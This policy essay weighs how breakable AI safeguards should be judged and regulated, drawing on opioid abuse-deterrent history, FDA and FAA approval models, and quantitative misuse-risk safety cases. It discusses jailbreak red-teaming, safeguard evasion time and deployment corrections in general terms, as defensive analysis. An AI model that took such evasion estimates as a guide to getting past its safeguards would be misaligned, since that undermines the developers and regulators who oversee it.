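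These are good reasons not to ban open models, but they do not show that developers should publish any model they like. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" and still argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes a model only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. This seems right, because it puts the hardest test before publication, the one decision nobody can reverse. But companies now follow very different standards, so one company may publish, with hardly any testing, a model similar to one that another considers too dangerous to publish.

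Governments also have limited means of enforcing such tiers. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the US government little room to regulate open-weight models at all. It is also unclear whether US courts would treat model weights as protected speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

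### "Others can do it too"

After OxyContin was reformulated, some people switched to heroin. Similarly, someone refused by Fable 5 can try another company's model. It isn't clear whether this makes a release easier or harder to defend. If rival models already give the same help, releasing one more adds little danger, but its safeguards also prevent little harm, and legitimate users put up with false positives with little benefit in return.

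A developer can therefore claim both that its safeguards prevent serious harm and that a jailbreak does not matter because other models offer the same help, but only if the two claims are about different tasks. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way. It showed that weaker models could find the easy flaws in Amazon's report, and maintained that the safeguards still protected the abilities only its strongest models had. These claims are consistent, but they have to be checked for each task.

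Heroin is also an imperfect counterpart to a rival AI model. People who switched from OxyContin to heroin were taking a drug more likely to kill them. A misuser who leaves the most capable model usually ends up with a weaker one, so switching may reduce the harm to victims. But if the misuser switches to a downloaded model, no developer can monitor what they do next. Nobody appears to have measured how many people switch models after a refusal, or what they do afterward.

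The argument also gets easier to make each time a developer acts on it, because each release gives the next company another rival model to cite. The help available to misusers can therefore keep growing while each company truthfully says that it added little.

### The case for approval before release

These differences are central to a dispute over whether governments should license AI models roughly as the FDA licenses drugs. Under this system, usually called *approval regulation*, a company cannot sell a product until a regulator has reviewed test evidence and approved the sale.

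The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes an early and detailed case for requiring approval before release, based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It compares AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and finds the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Its best argument is that an approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Without that requirement, the government has to show that a product already on sale is too dangerous. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which takes no position on creating a new agency, likewise finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market. The history of Opana ER supports both reports.

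*Safe before sale* also acknowledges three limits. Compliance is expensive, which favors large companies. The FDA evaluates medical devices for narrow uses, while a general-purpose model can have unexpected abilities. And regulators in a new field depend on the industry's own experts, whose employers have an interest in the result.

The two institutes disagree about what should need approval. AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, such as a hiring tool, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve the model itself, then separately approve high-risk uses. For deliberate misuse, the Ada Lovelace Institute has the stronger position. Criminals won't seek approval for what they do with a model, so requiring approval only for uses would miss the people it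 most needs to stop. A regulator could make approving general models manageable by testing for a few severe dangers instead of every possible harm.

AI Now Institute points out that the FDA requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective, because it cannot weigh benefits against risks otherwise. Supporters of AI licensing often neglect this point. AI models clearly have large benefits, but nobody requires a developer to measure the added benefits of a particular release and weigh them against the misuse it allows.

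### What an approval test would have to show

*Certified Safe* works out such a system in detail, borrowing mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would work as follows:

1. The company gets permission before training begins, after showing that it can protect the model from theft.
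2. During training, the regulator writes a list of safety requirements and the company plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, ideally without telling the company which.
4. The regulator issues a certificate that states how the company may release the model and what monitoring it must do.
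5. After release, the company reports incidents and the regulator inspects it. The regulator can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The scheme would have prevented some of the failures in opioid regulation. Purdue would have needed an experiment for each requirement, so it could not have claimed a lower risk of abuse based only on a hypothesis. The approval would also have included conditions and monitoring from the start.

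*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a major study of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, raises two of the hardest objections, both of which *Certified Safe* discusses. First, approval depends on a reasonably complete list of what a product must not do, and the risks of AI are too new for anyone to write one with confidence. Second, approval depends on data the regulator can trust, and companies have an incentive to slant their results. Experiments on a model are also harder for officials to observe than flight tests or clinical trials, and a company could submit one model for testing and release another. Carpenter and Ezell regard the seriousness of such problems as "an empirical question", so they do not rule out approval.

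*Certified Safe* answers the second objection with repeated experiments, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. It has less of an answer to the first. Of the 12 obstacles it grades, it calls three "shallow", four "blurry" because nobody yet knows how serious they are, and five "deep", meaning that approval cannot work without much more research:

- writing a complete list of requirements;
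- designing experiments that show a model meets them;
- stopping companies from secretly using or swapping in an uncertified model;
- keeping the computing threshold meaningful as training becomes more efficient;
- avoiding delays that cost the United States its lead in AI.

The fourth is already visible. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss equally dangerous ones in a few years.

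The aviation comparison also has a weakness that matters especially for misuse. Aircraft certification deals mostly with weather, wear and human error, whereas people who misuse AI models look for ways around the tests. In 2024 *Certified Safe* reported only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. The FDA's experience with abuse deterrents is less encouraging, but it is probably a better guide to misuse.

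It also suggests what standard to set. If the regulator required that nobody could jailbreak a model, it could not approve any, since AISI has jailbroken every frontier model it has tested. The regulator would instead have to decide how much a safeguard must deter misuse, by whom and compared with what, as the FDA does when it requires that a tablet "meaningfully" deter abuse. The FDA's advisers could not agree on what "meaningfully" meant, even after decades of opioid regulation.

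### Licensing without published rules

The United States may already have a form of approval for AI models, though no law establishes one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, it changed what the "voluntary" system in the June executive order meant for every other developer. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, after the company had limited the model's release at the government's request.

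Critics across the political spectrum share this view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an "FDA for AI" because it expects companies to capture the regulator and politicians to punish companies they dislike. Yet in August 2026 it called the informal American process even worse. The FDA at least follows established procedures and relies on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Anthropic had to negotiate in private because it had no published standard to meet, no public reasons to respond to and no formal way to appeal.

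The government has reasons to act quickly and withhold some details, but they do not explain why the rules themselves must be secret. Formal procedures take time. The FDA's took almost five years to reach a removal request for Opana ER, while GPT-5.6 spent less than two weeks in its limited preview before the reported approval. Some evidence about cyberattacks also has to stay secret. Yet as of October, the administration had not published even the framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

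Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president could use the same power to favor an ally, for instance by giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election but not the other's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The government could then act almost as quickly, and abuse would be easier to detect and reverse.

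### Amodei's proposals for law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory testing of models above a computing threshold. A qualified third party, either a government agency or private testers under government supervision, would test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favoritism.

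The short list is the plan's best feature because it avoids the impossible job of listing every harm and limits the grounds on which officials could punish a company. Amodei says Anthropic at first supported transparency rules because, in 2023 and 2024, it was unclear exactly what form the risks would take, and a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That is a reasonable defense of waiting, but the opioid record shows that the product is already in wide use by the time the evidence is clear.

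In November, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for a law: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can take over its own development, and slower development at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under such a law, a developer that passed every test could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness, which gives it a reason to keep improving a safeguard after approval.

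Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. A critic from the other side could object that a large company has much to gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Both objections are reasons to keep Anthropic from writing the tests, but neither shows that the tests are a bad idea.

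Congress may take up the question soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation, though the White House may resist it.

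## How can one judge whether a breakable safeguard is good enough?

Every frontier model can be jailbroken, so a regulator or developer has to ask how much harm a release would add, and whether its benefits are larger. The added harm per year is roughly

added harm = N × p × u × S

N is the number of misuse attempts, and p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguard before the developer stops the user. Uplift, u, is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of succeeding in the real world, compared with the next best tool. S is the harm that one success does. The expected harm from misuse is N × p × u × S, and a release is worthwhile if its benefits exceed this plus the harm from false positives.

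### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year to use a new model for attacks on businesses. A fifth of them find a jailbreak, and a quarter of those get what they need before the developer bans them, so p is 5 percent. Attacks succeed 20 percent of the time with the next best tool and 30 percent of the time with the new model, so u is 0.1. Each success costs the victim $200,000. The release then adds

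10,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $10 million

of harm a year. Suppose also that the model's benefits, beyond what existing models offer, are worth $100 million, and that false positives cost $20 million. The release then does $70 million more good than harm. The table shows what happens when something changes.

| Situation | Attempts | Get through | Uplift | Added harm | Benefits | False positives | Net |
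|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 5% | 0.1 | $10m | $100m | $20m | $70m |
| No safeguard | 10,000 | 100% | 0.1 | $200m | $100m | $0 | −$100m |
| More accurate classifier | 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.1 | $5m | $100m | $20m | $75m |
| Stricter classifier | 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.1 | $5m | $100m | $30m | $65m |
| Faster bans | 10,000 | 2% | 0.1 | $4m | $100m | $20m | $76m |
| Vetted users only | 1,000 | 5% | 0.1 | $1m | $40m | $8m | $31m |
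| Stronger rival models | 10,000 | 5% | 0.02 | $2m | $30m | $6m | $22m |

The stricter classifier stops as much misuse as the more accurate one, but here it makes the release slightly worse, because it prevents $5 million of harm and costs honest users $10 million. Vetting removes nine-tenths of the misuse attempts but also most of the benefits. Stronger rivals reduce the harm the release adds, but they also reduce its benefits, because customers could have used those rivals instead.

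The ranking depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If each one cost $2 million, open release with the original safeguard would do $20 million more harm than good, while release to vetted users would still have a net benefit of $22 million.

### Why rare catastrophes change the answer

A safeguard that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would be excellent protection against scams but poor protection against a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the success rate per attempt would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Red-teaming can hardly demonstrate such a rate. Even if every test attack failed, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, and the testers would have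 to resemble real attackers.

If people share a jailbreak, real attempts are not independent. For the same average success rate, sharing makes a year with no successes more likely, but it also makes a year with many successes more likely.

Attempts at mass murder are much rarer than attempts at fraud. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people with relevant education by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack spreads, then multiplies the result by the likely number of deaths.

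Righetti estimated the current risk at 0.15 percent a year. Without new safeguards, it would rise to about 1 percent if AI enabled another tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people plan attacks. Expected deaths, averaged over many years without an attack and a few terrible ones, would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and much of the evidence is expert judgment.

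A developer would be slow to learn from experience that its risk estimate was wrong. If it had raised the annual risk to 1 percent, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such attack in ten years.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, suggests that safeguards could reduce this risk considerably. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4 percent with protection against jailbreaks, closed model weights and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Because the survey combined these measures, it cannot show what jailbreak protection would achieve alone. Participants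 also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate the terms in this calculation. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Theirs covers a hypothetical hosted model and *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count something as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The method has five steps:

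1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers to them. The developer records how many requests each person fulfills for the time spent, and grades each answer against what the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty.
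4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, both without the model and with an unprotected version. They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying.
5. The developer adds the time that safeguards cost the novice and recalculates the risk.

The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the protected model and again with no model. The difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no model uses the unprotected model's success curve, apparently a misprint.)

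Safeguards enter through the success curve:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice makes per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get those requests past the safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice needs 50 requests and makes one a day, which takes 50 days with the unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 70 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would give up sooner does not reach it.

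This makes measured jailbreak times easier to interpret. A universal jailbreak that takes six hours to develop and then works on every request adds only six hours to a project lasting months. The safeguard would deter almost nobody who could develop that jailbreak or get it from someone else. It could still stop novices who can do neither, so the method depends on how red-teamers' skills compare with those of real misusers.

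### How long a repair may take

Clymer and colleagues also want red-teaming to continue after release. Testers would search the internet for jailbreaks and could buy them on black markets, as misusers might. The developer would update its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found techniques.

A simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak that nobody could fix shows how quickly the developer must react. With the example figures, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, which leaves a margin. If better safeguards cannot keep the forecast risk below the limit, the developer must restrict access.

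The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary. A developer can work out its own figure from the rule

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the risk is unacceptable

If the risk becomes unacceptable after 90 days, a developer that needs 20 days to notice a jailbreak and 10 to decide what to do has less than 60 days to fix it. If an attacker needs only two days, the attack will be over before the same developer notices the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where an attack can take days rather than months.

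Their trigger for withdrawal is a forecast, so the developer can act before anyone is hurt. By contrast, Anthropic's example of a jailbreak that would prompt immediate action is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

An incident-response plan can save time by settling decisions beforehand. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, recommend that developers agree on the triggers, on who has authority to act, and on what customers will use if they lose the model. The developer can then choose among five kinds of response:

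- blocking particular users or groups;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or filtering some of its abilities;
- forbidding certain uses;
- shutting it down.

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company limits use for everyone except emergency services and other critical customers on a list it drew up in advance. They acknowledge that a company may hesitate to restrict its own product because it could lose money and customers to less careful competitors. Their plan does not cover open-weight models.

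### Where the safety case can fail

A safety case depends on many claims being true at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an earlier case about cyber misuse. To be 95 percent confident in a conclusion that rested on seven independent parts, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would drop to 48 percent. The problem is less severe if the developer has chosen cautious figures throughout, because one mistaken claim need not push the risk over the limit. Barrett and colleagues also note that several separate arguments for the same claim could help.

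Some claims in the misuse case look doubtful in practice. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, though a well-publicized one probably would. The case also assumes that only novices matter, which would exclude the state-backed group that Anthropic caught using Claude Code for espionage.

It also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. This does not mean any contractor misused the model, but a developer who had calculated the classifiers' strength perfectly could still have been wrong about the protection on that traffic.

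Clymer and colleagues describe their own calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that piling up cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism, finding significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted safety cases from other industries.

Later work has made the calculation more detailed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, and breaks an attack into steps with separate chances of success. Experts give a range for each figure, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total. One advantage of numerical predictions is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as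 much damage and losses do not rise, the modelers have to explain why.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI available at the time increased the risk in seven. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, and their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than for probabilities. Red-teaming cannot settle the disagreements about quantities, because it mainly measures the chance of getting past a safeguard.

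Developers' own standards are less exact. In May 2025 Anthropic required safeguards that would make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's weapons-related abilities, but this does not specify how persistent an attacker has to be. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than the danger of a misaligned model.

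### The same calculation for an opioid

The calculation for an abuse-deterrent opioid has to include substitution, because the replacement may be more dangerous than the original drug:

change in harm = (people who switch × harm from the replacement) − (people who stop using the old tablet × harm from that tablet)

Harm here means average harm per person. Suppose 1,000 people stop snorting a tablet and 250 of them take up heroin. If heroin is four times as deadly per person, the number of deaths stays the same. If it is more than four times as deadly, the deterrent increases deaths.

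For AI, the first formula already allows for switching, because it measures uplift against the next best tool.

Drug-liking trials do not measure substitution, and leaving it out of a forecast means assuming it is zero. For OxyContin, that would have been a serious mistake if the later estimates of heroin deaths are right. The table compares what researchers measured for the reformulated tablet with what they know about AI.

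| Quantity | Reformulated OxyContin | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Surveys, treatment centers and poison centers gave imperfect estimates | Developers can count blocked requests but publish no full count of malicious ones |
| Chance of getting through | Laboratories could measure the effort; the share of people who would give up was an assumption | Red-teamers measure effort; real attackers' skill and patience are assumptions |
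| Remaining appeal or uplift | A trial measured how much recreational users liked the drug | Tests measure help with tasks; the effect on real attacks is mostly expert judgment |
| Severity | Researchers counted overdoses but struggled to link them to one product | Some cybercrime losses are known; figures for catastrophes are estimates |
| Substitution | Economists estimated it years later | Nobody appears to have measured it |
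| Benefits | Trials measured pain relief | No one is required to measure what each release adds |
| Burden on legitimate users | Analysts estimated the extra cost of deterrent opioids | Some developers publish false-positive rates, but not what the blocked work was worth |

Drug regulators had better data on attempts and benefits than AI developers publish, but they still missed the effect that may have offset the lives saved.

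Even a good measurement of uplift on one task is weak evidence of how much harm would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A novice who becomes much better at laboratory work would still have to want to cause an epidemic, and would have to avoid getting caught.

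A developer can work with uncertain figures by asking how wrong they would have to be to reverse the decision. In the invented example of attacks on businesses, the harm would have to be more than eight times the estimate for the release to do more harm than good. Better data might rule out an error that large for some kinds of cybercrime. But for a deliberately caused epidemic, the top of Righetti's range is about 250 times the bottom, so an eightfold margin would be far too small.
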